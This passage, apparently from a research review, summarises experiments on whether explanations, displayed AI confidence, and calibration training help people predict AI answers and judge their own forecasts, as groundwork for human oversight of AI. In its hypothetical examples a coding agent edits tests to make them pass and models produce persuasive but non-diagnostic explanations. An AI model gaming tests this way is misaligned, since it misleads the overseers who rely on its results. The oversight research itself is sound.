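Explanations made no overall difference on the questions that AI models wrote. They may have helped a little on the four kinds of question that Hong and Roth designed, but each result is based on only 100 predictions, so even a gain of six points is weak evidence. The most worrying results were for questions that reverse an assumption, such as whether the top of Mount Fuji would stick out of the Sea of Japan if the sea were 4,000 metres higher. Participants were wrong about the model's answers to these questions more often than they were right, with or without an explanation.

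Participants also wrote down their reasons, which suggest when explanations help. They did best when the explanation contained a rule that the model then applied to the follow-up question. In other cases they abandoned a correct prediction because of a detail that was, in Hong and Roth's words, "persuasive but not diagnostic". One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

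Hong and Roth interpret their results more favourably, concluding that explanations help users anticipate a model. They base this partly on AI judges that did the same task and improved much more than people did, by about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. However, the AI judges could decline to guess, which counted as wrong, while people always had to guess. In one typical condition, the weaker judge's accuracy rose from 48% to 81%, but the share of questions it attempted also rose, from 57% to 91%. If it had tossed a coin for the questions it skipped, its accuracy would have risen from 69% to 85%. That gain is still large, so the explanations did contain useful information. But the AI judge and the human participants made the same prediction only about 60% of the time, so its improvement is poor evidence that people can use that information.

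The rise in confidence should also be discounted somewhat. Everyone completed the phases in the same order, so practice may have contributed. Participants rated how confident they were that they could "reason about" the robot's answer, and an explanation gives them more to reason about even if it does not help. The instructions included sample justifications for each phase, but only those for the first phase included an unsure one. The five-point scale cannot show how overconfident participants were, and the averages do not show whether they were surer of their correct predictions than of their wrong ones.

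### Longer answers and expressions of doubt

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people for probabilities, so their experiments measure calibration and discrimination. The 301 American participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. This is close to forecasting whether an AI will succeed, but seeing the answer gives people more information.

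A language model also assigns its own answer a probability that users do not normally see. The three models tested gave a correct answer a higher probability than a wrong one 75% to 78% of the time. Participants' estimates were higher for the correct answer only 59% to 60% of the time, little better than guessing. Participants who thought they knew a subject well did no better at judging the model's answers on it.

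People also overestimated the models' accuracy, partly because of the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that covered the full range of the models' own confidence, so the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. Anyone used to a more reliable chatbot would look overconfident on these questions. But the choice of questions does not explain why people were so poor at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

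In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and to give a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the typical lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at picking out the correct answers. A correct answer received a higher estimate than an incorrect one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none.

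Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons why models write this way. Developers train them on the preferences of human raters, who tend to like longer, more detailed answers. And once a model has committed to an answer, it may generate whatever text makes that answer seem most likely. Other research supports the idea that people respond to the mere presence of an explanation. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people treated explanations as a general sign of competence and did not judge each on its content. In *The Illusion of Competence* (2024), people saw explanations from a system that answers questions about pictures, but had difficulty using them to work out what the system could and could not do.

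Expressions of doubt also had a strong effect, and a more useful one. Participants gave much lower estimates when the model wrote "I am not sure". The researchers then kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's own probability, so that the model expressed doubt when that probability was low. People's calibration and discrimination were both better with these responses than with the models' normal explanations. This shows that people can use a verbal cue if it carries information, although nobody in the experiment used a system that consistently worded its answers this way.

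The matched wording did not help participants answer the questions themselves, because they knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Overseers may benefit more, because they can escalate a doubtful case by sending it to closer review or holding an action, without knowing the right answer.

### How an AI's displayed confidence affects people's own

Some systems display their confidence as a number. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such numbers influence people's self-confidence. The 270 participants used personal details to guess whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They completed 40 cases alone, then 40 with an AI, giving their own guess and confidence before seeing the AI's, and then another 40 alone. The AI was right in 80% of its cases, and its average confidence was also about 80%. The participants were right 64%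 of the time.

Participants' average confidence moved closer to 80% while they worked with the AI, and stayed closer afterwards than it had been at the start. The researchers found no sign that participants who only watched the AI make decisions, as a supervisor would, were affected less. Another group could revise their answers after seeing the AI's. On average, their confidence differed from the AI's by 7.9 percentage points for their first answers and 3.0 points for their final answers.

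The AI's confidence suited its own accuracy but not the participants'. While working with the AI, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so any move towards its confidence level made their calibration worse. At the start, more accurate participants were slightly more confident than the others, but this relationship disappeared. Outcome feedback (learning after each case whether the guess was right) reduced the drift towards the AI's confidence, and with it the researchers could no longer detect a lasting effect once the AI was gone.

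These ratings concern people's own guesses about income, so they only suggest what might happen to forecasts of an AI. The experiment also had no group that completed the middle stage without an AI, or with a less confident one, so confidence may have risen partly because participants got used to the task. Li and colleagues point out that some people who started above 80% came down, but extreme ratings often become less extreme when people repeat a task, even without an AI. If people's confidence does drift toward the AI's, that could be useful, and the researchers suggest giving overconfident users an AI that expresses less confidence.

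### Wrong advice and "I don't know"

In five experiments, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*) asked 3,132 participants six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some had access to advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that the researchers had found to get nearly all of these questions wrong. The participants did not know this.

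This study also measures people's confidence in their own answers, not in their predictions about the AI. The researchers recorded confidence in one experiment, with 812 participants, some of whom earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

| Group | Said "I don't know" | Correct | Average confidence (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 17% | 28% | 29.6 |
| AI available | 1% | 10% | 75.9 |
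| No AI, money at stake | 21% | 33% | 37.7 |
| AI available, money at stake | 2% | 17% | 73.5 |

If the confidence scale is read as a percentage, people without AI were close to calibrated, with 30% confidence and 28% of answers correct. People with AI were off by about 66 percentage points. They were also less accurate than people without AI, so some of them must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right, rather than only using wrong advice to fill gaps in their knowledge. Across all the experiments, when no money was at stake, 27.5% of answers were correct without AI and 9.2% with it.

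Payment helped only a little. In another experiment, the researchers reminded participants of the payments before every question. "I don't know" responses rose from 32% to 41% without AI, and from 2% to 8% with it. At those rates, people without AI lost about half a cent per question, while people with AI lost about 6 cents and would have done better to decline every time. Payment also made participants ask for advice less often and raised their accuracy. The researchers conclude that AI had affected participants' willingness to use their own judgement, not their ability to use it. The results were similar when the advice appeared automatically.

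The participants arguably behaved sensibly, since chatbots answer most questions correctly and nobody had warned them that these questions were chosen to make the AI fail. Several newer models often answered all but the hardest of them correctly. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether advice that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers to the same degree. However, people can also be overconfident when AI helps them. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes research by Fernandes and colleagues in which access to a language model raised people's scores on logic problems by about 3 points, but they still overestimated their scores by about 4 points.

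The error described in this objection is also the one that matters for oversight. Someone who adopts an AI's answer with 76% confidence is in effect predicting that the AI is right, based on chatbots in general. The advice gave no sign that questions about small visual details were different.

### Explanations that readers can check

An explanation can be more than a cue if the reader can test it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of task. In the first, 27 students solved puzzles by finding the missing panel in a visual pattern. They answered alone, saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, either in words or as a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. They could revise their answer after each step.

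| Stage | Correct | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved accuracy without raising confidence. The explanation made people slightly more confident but no more accurate, which is the same pattern that Hong and Roth found.

The second task used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The researchers chose ten questions, of which ChatGPT-5 had answered six correctly. Students who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5% right, while those who also saw its explanations got 72.5%, better than the AI's own 60%. The students who saw explanations accepted more of the AI's correct answers (89% compared with 63%) and replaced more of its wrong answers with the right one (47.5% compared with 27.5%). If the explanations had only made students trust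 the AI more, those students would have corrected fewer of its errors.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that it matters whether an explanation takes the same form as the problem. A reader can compare each step of a verbal argument with the text of a logic question, but has to translate a verbal account of a visual pattern back into shapes before checking it. Showing the AI's probabilities did not help with the logic questions, since the model often gave high probabilities to wrong answers.

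The comparison does not prove that checking made the difference, because the two tasks also used different AI models and different explanations, and each group in the LSAT experiment had only 20 students. Some other evidence also suggests that checking matters. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the response cited sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies, both of which give a reader something to check.

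Overseers who could check an explanation may not do so if they already feel sure. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the underlying evidence tended to trust the AI less, while those who used its explanations tended to trust it more. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed", which suggests that distrust led to the checking rather than the reverse. Even the LSAT students who saw explanations left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected. They rated their trust in the AI at 4.45 out of 5, although it was wrong on four of the ten questions.

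## Which training corrects the level of confidence

Fluent explanations and displayed probabilities can make overseers more confident without making them more accurate. One remedy is to show people how often they are right and let them adjust their confidence. Psychologists have tried this since at least the 1950s, and some of the training brings people's average confidence closer to their accuracy. Telling good predictions from bad ones is a separate skill that mostly needs different training.

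Participants in this section's experiments answered quiz questions, dated works of art, forecast sports results and world events, or judged images of blood cells. None were trained to forecast what an AI system will do, so the results apply to oversight only by analogy.

Suppose an overseer makes 20 forecasts with 90% confidence and 15 come true. The overseer is right 75% of the time and is therefore overconfident by 15 percentage points. The kind of training determines what the overseer would see.

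| Training | What the overseer sees |
|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | "Right" or "wrong" after each forecast |
| Scoring-rule feedback | A score that combines confidence and outcome, here a Brier score of 0.21 |
| Calibration feedback | A summary or graph over many cases: 90% confident, 75% right |
| Instruction in probabilistic reasoning | General advice, such as to start from how often similar things have happened |
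| Observing another agent's probabilities | The probability that an AI or another person gives in each case |

### Outcome feedback

Outcome feedback gives overseers enough information to discover the 15-point gap, but they have to count their own successes and failures. A single failure proves little, because forecasts made with 90% confidence should fail one time in ten. Even ten results can mislead, since an overseer who is right 75% of the time has about a one in four chance of seeing no more than one failure, as they would expect at 90% confidence.

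The evidence on outcome feedback is mixed. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* cites a 1994 study of perceptual judgements by Baranski and Petrusic as evidence that outcome feedback does not improve calibration. However, in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, Stone and Opel (2000) describe a later study in which the same two researchers found that it improved calibration on a difficult task but not on an easy one. In another experiment they describe, Arkes and colleagues gave people five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who learned how badly they had done became slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while the others remained overconfident. Stankov and Crawford found that outcome feedback made people more overconfident on a vocabulary test.

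Stone and Opel suggest that outcome feedback helps when it shows people accurately how well they are doing overall. The five trick questions did this abruptly. The people who took the vocabulary test presumably came away thinking they were doing better than they were. If this is right, an overseer who watches an AI system behave as expected nine times in a row will mostly become more confident, whether or not they were already overconfident.

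### Scoring-rule feedback

The Brier score is one of several scoring rules that reward honesty. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, argues that a rule meant for practice also needs other properties. Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, tested feedback based on a rule designed for practice. They wanted training that could reach many people, since the methods known to work usually require intensive sessions with an experienced trainer. The feedback did not improve calibration in either of their two experiments, which had 610 and 871 participants.

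A likely reason is that people cannot tell from a single score what to change. An overseer who says 90% and is right 75% of the time gets a Brier score of 0.21. Someone who says 70% and is right 70% of the time gets the same score, but is perfectly calibrated and can improve only by learning more about the subject. Neither can tell from the score whether to lower their confidence.

### Calibration feedback

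Calibration feedback shows both the size and the direction of the error. In the best-known test, *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), participants attended 11 sessions, each with 200 two-choice general knowledge questions, and gave a probability for each question. After each session they saw their scores and a graph of their calibration, and discussed these with a researcher for five to ten minutes. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions produced the same pattern.

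People learned a lot at once and little afterwards, which suggests that they learned something simple, such as "my numbers are too high". Stone and Opel similarly propose that people form a judgement and turn it into a number in separate steps, and that calibration training affects only the number.

Their own experiment tested whether the two can change independently. In it, 84 students who knew little about art history viewed 100 slides of artworks and gave the probability that each work came from the later of two periods. The researchers then split them into three groups. In the first, each student saw a graph of their own calibration and spent a few minutes with a researcher, who advised them to avoid extreme probabilities where appropriate. The second group heard a 30-minute lecture on the features of each period, and the third did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged 100 new slides.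 In the table, average confidence is the sum of the published figures for accuracy and overconfidence.

| Slides and training | Correct, before → after | Average confidence, before → after | Overconfidence in points, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, calibration feedback | 56% → 58% | 75% → 69% | 19 → 11 |
| Hard, art lecture | 57% → 71% | 75% → 90% | 18 → 18 |
| Hard, no training | 58% → 60% | 77% → 77% | 19 → 17 |
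| Easy, calibration feedback | 73% → 75% | 77% → 72% | 4 → −2 |
| Easy, art lecture | 74% → 81% | 78% → 92% | 4 → 11 |
| Easy, no training | 75% → 79% | 80% → 82% | 5 → 2 |

Calibration feedback lowered the students' confidence by about 6 points on the hard slides and 4 on the easy ones. They had been far more overconfident on the hard slides, so their confidence needed to fall much more there. Their correction was closer to a general reduction, which left them too confident on the hard slides and slightly underconfident on the easy ones. After training, they rarely answered 0% or 100%, and most of their answers were between 30% and 70%.

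The lecture had the opposite effect. Students learned something useful from it, but on the easy slides their confidence rose twice as much as their accuracy. Stone and Opel point out that the lecturer presented the features of each period as firm rules, so students may reasonably have expected to get nearly everything right. A course on how a particular AI model works could make overseers overconfident in the same way if it never shows them how often their forecasts are wrong.

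Calibration feedback helped only modestly, though. Compared with the untrained group, the fall in overconfidence was only just statistically significant on the hard slides and not significant on the easy ones. On the hard slides, the Brier score of students who received the feedback improved from 0.293 to 0.259, still worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. The students who heard the lecture improved from 0.287 to 0.233, although they remained just as overconfident. For people who know very little about a subject, teaching them about it may therefore be more useful than calibration feedback.

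Calibration feedback also worked in most other experiments. Benson and Önkal, whose work Stone and Opel review, found that it reduced overconfidence in forecasts of football games. But Sharp, Cutler and Penrod found no improvement in calibration when people had to supply their own answers to general knowledge questions instead of choosing between two.

More recent studies have replaced the human trainer with software. Stone, Luu and colleagues (2023), in *Automated calibration training for forecasters*, tried automated individual feedback on forecasts of baseball games and on a more controlled forecasting task. Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023), in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, had 153 business students make 52 forecasts of American college football over 11 weeks. The more challenging version of their app took less than 30 minutes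 and modestly reduced overconfidence. The researchers describe the study as exploratory, and the result depends on statistically matching similar students. Still, half an hour with an app is much easier to arrange for a team of overseers than repeated sessions with a psychologist.

### Instruction in probabilistic reasoning

The largest test of training comes from a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts made by 2,860 volunteers over three years. The agency deliberately chose difficult questions, such as who would win an election in Taiwan. Because the volunteers were predicting real future events, their forecasts resemble predictions of an AI system's behaviour more closely than quiz answers do.

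The researchers randomly assigned forecasters to work alone or in online teams, with or without an hour of online training at the start of the year. The training advised forecasters to

- consider how often similar events had happened before,
- average several opinions, including their own at different times,
- use statistical models where they could, and
- beware of both overconfidence and excessive caution.

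Trainees also took a short test in which they rated their confidence in each answer and then learned how accurate they had been.

Among people who worked alone, overconfidence averaged 4.3 points without training and 2.0 points with it. Most of the difference came from lower confidence (63.5% with training, 64.9% without), and the rest from slightly higher accuracy. In teams, overconfidence was 2.8 points without training and 0.7 with it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The effect of training lasted through the forecasting year, which Moore and colleagues found surprising.

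Training therefore roughly halved overconfidence, but there was little to correct. The forecasters were unusually well educated (26% had doctorates) and many spent several hours a week on the task, so training might help other people more. Training did not eliminate the worst errors. Across all the forecasters, about 8% of forecasts expressed complete certainty, and only 84% of these came true, compared with 90% of those made with 95% confidence. Accuracy dropped near 100% confidence in both the trained and untrained groups.

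The tournament is also a long test of scoring-rule feedback, because every forecaster's average Brier score was updated whenever a question closed. Forecasters with three years' experience were no better calibrated than those with one. Moore and colleagues suspect that regular feedback helped to preserve the benefits of the initial training, but their data cannot show this because everyone received it. The data also cannot show whether the training worked because of the advice, the warning about overconfidence or the short test, which itself gave a little feedback.

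Some separate evidence supports advising people to consider why they might be wrong. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suspected that people become overconfident because they look for evidence that supports an answer they have already chosen. They had participants list reasons for and against each possible answer before choosing one. Later confidence researchers credit this work with showing that deliberately considering why one might be wrong can reduce overconfidence. An overseer could do this without any record of past forecasts, by writing down why the AI might not behave as expected.

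### Observing an AI's probabilities

People can also learn how confident to be by watching someone else. Li and colleagues found that people's confidence moves towards an AI's, and suggested giving overconfident users a less confident AI. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* tested a similar idea in a preregistered experiment with 300 novices, who judged the probability that a white blood cell was cancerous.

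After studying 40 example cells, participants judged 100 cells in the first phase and saw the right answer after each. In the second phase they judged another 100 and, after each judgment, saw an image-recognition model's prediction. The researchers truthfully told them the model was about 94% accurate. In the final phase they judged 180 cells with no feedback and no AI, and a better Brier score gave them a better chance of winning a $4 bonus.

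All participants saw predictions from the same model, in one of three forms. One group saw the model's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy because its developers had trained it to reproduce the average probabilities given by skilled human judges. Another group saw probabilities recalibrated to match the model's accuracy. These were therefore much more extreme, at most 10% or at least 90% for over 80% of the cells. The third group saw only a label, cancerous or not.

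| What the group saw | Calibration error | Resolution | Accuracy | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious probabilities | 0.063 → 0.041 | 0.058 → 0.068 | 70% → 74% | 0.29 → 0.55 |
| Recalibrated probabilities | 0.062 → 0.068 | 0.059 → 0.061 | 69% → 72% | 0.28 → 0.28 |
| Labels only | 0.067 → 0.067 | 0.047 → 0.052 | 67% → 70% | 0.29 → 0.33 |

The figures compare the first phase with the last. Calibration error, the reliability term of the Brier score (lower is better), fell only in the group that saw the cautious probabilities. Accuracy rose by similar amounts in all three groups. Resolution rose a little more in the cautious group than in the others, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

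By Murphy's formula, the cautious group's Brier score improved from about 0.255 to 0.223, and about two-thirds of the gain came from calibration.

People learned nothing about calibration from the model's well-calibrated probabilities, because the more accurate an AI is, the more its probabilities resemble outcome feedback and the less they show what reasonable doubt looks like. If an AI were always right, its calibrated probabilities would all be 0% or 100%, so seeing them would be the same as seeing the right answers. The novices were right about 70% of the time, so they needed an example from somebody less certain than the model.

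The experiment also gives some further evidence that outcome feedback and scores may not be enough to improve calibration. Everyone saw 100 right answers in the first phase, and after every 50 cells they saw the chance of a bonus that their score would have earned. The two groups that did not see cautious probabilities were still as badly calibrated in the last phase as they had been on average in the first. This comparison is only suggestive, because there was no group without feedback.

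### The linear in log-odds model

Calibration error shows how far people's probabilities are from the truth, but not in what way. To find this out, the researchers used the linear in log-odds model, which relates the probability x that somebody states to the probability p that the event really happens:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α × log(x / (1 − x)) + β

p / (1 − p) is the odds, so a probability of 90% corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. If α is 1 and β is 0, stated and true probabilities are equal. Stated probabilities are too extreme (too close to 0% or 100%) when α is below 1, and too cautious when α is above 1. β measures a general tendency to state probabilities that are too low (positive β) or too high (negative β). In this experiment β was small and close to zero by the end, so the examples below leave it out.

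When β is zero, the true odds are the stated odds raised to the power α. If someone with an α of 0.29 states 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, the true odds are 9 to the power 0.29, or about 1.9 to 1, a probability of 65%.

| Stated probability | True probability if α = 0.29 | True probability if α = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 58% | 65% |
| 90% | 65% | 77% |
| 99% | 79% | 93% |

Among participants who saw cautious probabilities, the average α rose from 0.29 to 0.55. This was a large improvement, but they were still overconfident, since an answer of 90% now corresponded to a true probability of about 77%. At the start, almost half of the answers from all participants were at most 10% or at least 90%. By the end, the group that saw cautious probabilities gave such answers less than 40% of the time.

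### Whether the judgements became more informative

α might rise because people move all their answers towards 50% by the same rule, or because they learn which cells are hard to classify and become less sure about those. Only the second kind of learning would help an overseer choose which cases to check.

Accuracy and resolution do not fully separate these possibilities. Accuracy depends only on whether an answer is above or below 50%, so it would not show that somebody had learned to say 60% for hard cells and 90% for easy ones. Resolution reduces a set of judgements to one number, and two sets with the same resolution can lead to different decisions.

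The researchers therefore used a comparison based on mathematician David Blackwell's work. For example, Ann and Bob are both perfectly calibrated and are judging whether cells are cancerous, as half of them are. Ann gives every cell a 50% chance of being cancerous, while Bob gives half of the cells a 20% chance and the rest an 80% chance. Both average 50%, but Bob's answers are more spread out. Anyone deciding which patients to treat would do at least as well with Bob's answers as with Ann's, however serious each kind of mistake is. Bob's judgements are therefore called "Blackwell more informative" than Ann's.

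Before measuring the spread, the researchers used the linear in log-odds model to calibrate each participant's answers in each phase. If a participant had only moved every answer towards 50% by the model's rule, this correction would undo the change and the spread would stay the same. Any increase in spread after the correction must have another cause, such as the participant learning which cells deserve more doubt.

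The corrected answers became very slightly more spread out in all three groups. The increase was no larger for people who had seen the AI's probabilities than for those who had seen only labels, which did not show how doubtful each cell was. Participants had copied the cautious AI's general level of certainty without learning which cells to be certain about. The researchers had not preregistered this analysis and judged the result from graphs without a statistical test, so participants may have learned a little about individual cells. The experiment also covered only one session, one model and one task, so nobody knows whether the improvement lasts or would help people judge anything else.

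### Applying the correction to AI behaviour

The training that works corrects overseers' confidence in something like the way relabelling would help the overconfident Overseer C. A company with a record of an overseer's forecasts can relabel them without training anyone, but training is useful because overseers often act on how sure they feel at the time. In *Thinking without knowing*, by Stone, Parker and colleagues (2023), people with more unjustified confidence in their knowledge of blackjack placed larger bets and used hints less. Manipulating people's confidence also produced these effects, so the confidence itself seems to have caused the behaviour. An overseer who feels less sure may likewise check more, although no experiment has tested this with forecasts of AI behaviour.

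Training that lowers everyone's confidence helps only those who are too confident on average. It would have made the average forecast worse in the experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, where people slightly underestimated ChatGPT. The cautious AI helped the novices by lowering their confidence, which might harm someone who was already too hesitant. Deliberately cautious probabilities would also be a poor guide for an overseer who uses them to predict whether the AI will succeed. The researchers who ran the blood-cell experiment say that any such teaching signal should be openly labelled, and that the AI's real probabilities should remain available.

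Calibration feedback also needs many scored cases. If an overseer is right in 75 of 100 forecasts, their true accuracy could plausibly be from about 66% to 84%. A hundred forecasts are therefore enough to reveal overconfidence of 15 points, but not of 5. One person would need more than 2,000 forecasts to detect an error of 2 points, the amount that remained among the trained forecasters who worked alone in the tournament.

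Even a long record of forecasts can contain less information than it seems to. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, argue that people who do not learn the outcomes as they go should expect to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if they regard the events as independent. Suppose an overseer is 80% sure that a coding agent never edits a test to make it pass, and makes 50 forecasts that all depend on this belief. The forecasts will probably all come true or all fail, so together they may be worth little more than a single forecast, and neither result would show that 80% was unreasonable. Kadane and Lichtenstein conclude that efforts to train people to be calibrated "may be misplaced". Their objection has less force when outcomes arrive quickly, because the overseer can revise the belief after a few failures. They also do not think it explains away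 the overconfidence found in earlier experiments.

Finally, practice on quizzes may not be enough. The improvement that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff produced carried over modestly to several related kinds of probability judgement and not at all to two others. Nobody has tested whether it would carry over to forecasts of an AI system's behaviour, so it is safer to train overseers on scored forecasts of the system they will oversee.

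## Whether training helps people tell their good predictions from their bad ones

An overseer can learn from calibration feedback that they were right only three times in four when they said they were "90% sure". To choose which forecasts to check, they need to know which ones will be wrong, and the feedback doesn't show that.

This skill, discrimination, is also harder to teach, because overseers have to find a warning sign in the case itself and notice it in time. For example, a coding agent might edit tests mainly after two failed repairs. An overseer cannot learn this pattern from being told only "you are overconfident by 15 points."

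The training experiments in this section used judgements of brightness, memory tests and medical diagnoses. None trained people to predict what an AI system would do.

### Eight sessions of feedback on confidence

The most encouraging result comes from *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* (Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues, 2019). Of the 102 online workers who began the experiment, 61 finished it and passed the quality checks. They looked at pairs of shapes or words, chose the one with brighter lines, and rated their confidence from 1 (very low) to 4 (very high). The software kept adjusting the brightness so that everyone answered correctly about 75% of the time, because any improvement in telling right answers from wrong ones might otherwise have come from the task getting easier.

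The first and last of the ten sessions tested participants, without feedback, on the brightness task and on a memory task in which they said which of two images they had seen before. In each of the eight sessions between them, participants made 270 brightness judgements and received points after every 27. The 32 people in the control group earned points for the difficulty level they had reached. The 29 in the trained group earned points for how closely their confidence matched their accuracy, measured as one minus the Brier score.

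The table compares how the two groups changed between the first and last sessions. The effect sizes are partial eta-squared, calculated from the published test statistics. By convention, 0.06 is a medium effect and 0.14 a large one.

| Measure | Change in the trained group | Effect size | Same gain with untrained images? | Same gain on the memory task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (one minus Brier) | Rose | 0.39 | Yes | Yes |
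| Average confidence | Rose | 0.46 | Yes | Unclear |
| Efficiency (meta-d′ divided by d′) | Rose | 0.11 | Yes | Unclear |

Efficiency, the measure of discrimination that adjusts for skill, rose in the trained group and did not change significantly in the control group. This effect was much smaller than the effect on average confidence.

The evidence for transfer is also stronger for the overall score than for efficiency. For the overall score, the data favoured an equal gain on both tasks by about ten to one. For efficiency, the data were almost evenly balanced, so the experiment cannot show whether better discrimination carried over to the memory task. Carpenter and colleagues note that efficiency on that task was already high at the start, which left little room for improvement.

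The control group makes this experiment stronger than most earlier ones. In a 1958 study of confidence training, the participants who received feedback reported being much more enthusiastic than the others, so they may simply have tried harder. In this experiment, both groups received points and had similar chances of a bonus.

### How a rise in confidence can look like better discrimination

The scoring rule treated the four confidence ratings as probabilities of 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%. If someone is right 75% of the time and gives every answer the same rating, their ratings don't help identify which answers are right.

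| Rating given every time | Points if right | Points if wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

Switching from 2 to 3 raises this person's score from 0.64 to 0.81 without making them any better at telling their good predictions from their bad ones. A 2 is the better rating only when the answer is more likely wrong than right, and in a two-choice task even a guess is right half the time. Participants could therefore earn more by almost never using the lower half of the scale. The trained group became more confident in their first training session and stayed that way.

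Efficiency is supposed to be unaffected by such shifts, but Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022) argue in *Metacognitive Improvement* that they may have affected it here. They reanalysed the original data and found that the trained group's advantage in efficiency had appeared by the first training session. From then until the end of training, the change in efficiency did not differ significantly between the two groups. By that first session, participants had also started to earn rewards, and the trained group had learned that a rating of 1 meant "certainly wrong", when they could reasonably have taken it to mean "a guess".

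Rouy and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to use two ratings consistently than four. For example, suppose an overseer feels sure about 60 forecasts, of which 57 come true, and unsure about 40, of which 23 come true. She makes half of each kind in the morning, when she rates the sure ones 3 and the unsure ones 2, and half in the afternoon, when she rates them 4 and 3. A rating of 3 can therefore mean either feeling, and the area under her type 2 ROC curve, a measure of discrimination, is 0.71. If a bonus leads her to use 4 and 3 all day, the area rises to 0.78. Her ratings are then more useful to a colleague who reads them, but the overseer is no better at sensing which forecasts will fail.

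Carpenter and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. When they artificially raised the confidence ratings from the first session, the overall score improved but efficiency fell, so a simple shift in confidence would not produce the gain they found. However, the simulation kept any inconsistency in the original ratings, so it does not rule out that people became more consistent in their ratings. Earlier studies found that the ratio of meta-d′ to d′, which measures efficiency, changes with average confidence, while Rahnev found only a weak dependence.

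Rouy and colleagues then repeated the training with rewards in every session and a scale on which a rating of 1 meant a 50% chance of being right. They compared 18 newly trained people with the original control group. The results were about six times more likely if training had no effect on efficiency than if it had one. Although efficiency did not improve overall, its biggest change still tended to come after the biggest change in confidence. Carpenter and colleagues had seen the same timing and suggested that a shift in confidence prepares people to learn discrimination, but this timing evidently also occurs when people learn none.

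Eighteen people is a small sample, even though the researchers had specified in advance when they would stop recruiting. The new group also began with somewhat higher efficiency, which may have left less room for improvement. Participants learned the scoring rule and practised with feedback on each rating before the first measurement, so the experiment could not have detected any improvement in discrimination from a few minutes of explanation. It is better evidence that eight further sessions of practice add nothing than that training has no effect.

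### Larger samples and other kinds of training

*The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* (Haddara and Rahnev, 2022) reports a much larger test of feedback on individual answers, with 518 adults in two experiments. About half the participants learned after every trial of a perceptual task whether they were right. Even after seven days of training, the feedback had not improved their perception or their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. It did improve their calibration and made them less inclined to favour one answer over the other. Haddara and Rahnev conclude that feedback helps people adjust their strategy, at least in perception.

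This suggests that an overseer who learns after each forecast whether it was right may become better calibrated without getting better at choosing what to check. It doesn't directly contradict Carpenter and colleagues, who gave feedback on confidence itself. Their control group, which received feedback only on performance, did not improve in efficiency either.

Practice that improves the underlying skill does not necessarily help either. In *Metacognitive Confidence Increases with, but Does Not Determine, Visual Perceptual Learning*, people's confidence rose along with their accuracy at a visual task, but it did not distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones significantly better than before.

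A meta-analysis by Zhai, Yang and colleagues, *Impact of Cognitive Training on Metacognitive Abilities*, seems more encouraging. It combines 46 articles and reports an average benefit of 0.59 standard deviations. But 35 of the studies used questionnaires or interviews, which mostly measure how people describe their own thinking. Only five measured efficiency, with an average benefit of 0.62 and a plausible range from 0.17 to 1.07. Another five measured discrimination without adjusting for skill, and their average benefit of 0.33 could be due to chance.

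The training ranged from classroom teaching to meditation, and Zhai and colleagues found signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. They also report that three days of visual training did not make people's confidence more accurate, and that efficiency fell in a group that practised body scanning, a form of meditation. The average is therefore poor evidence that any particular training would help an overseer.

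### Feedback on medical diagnoses

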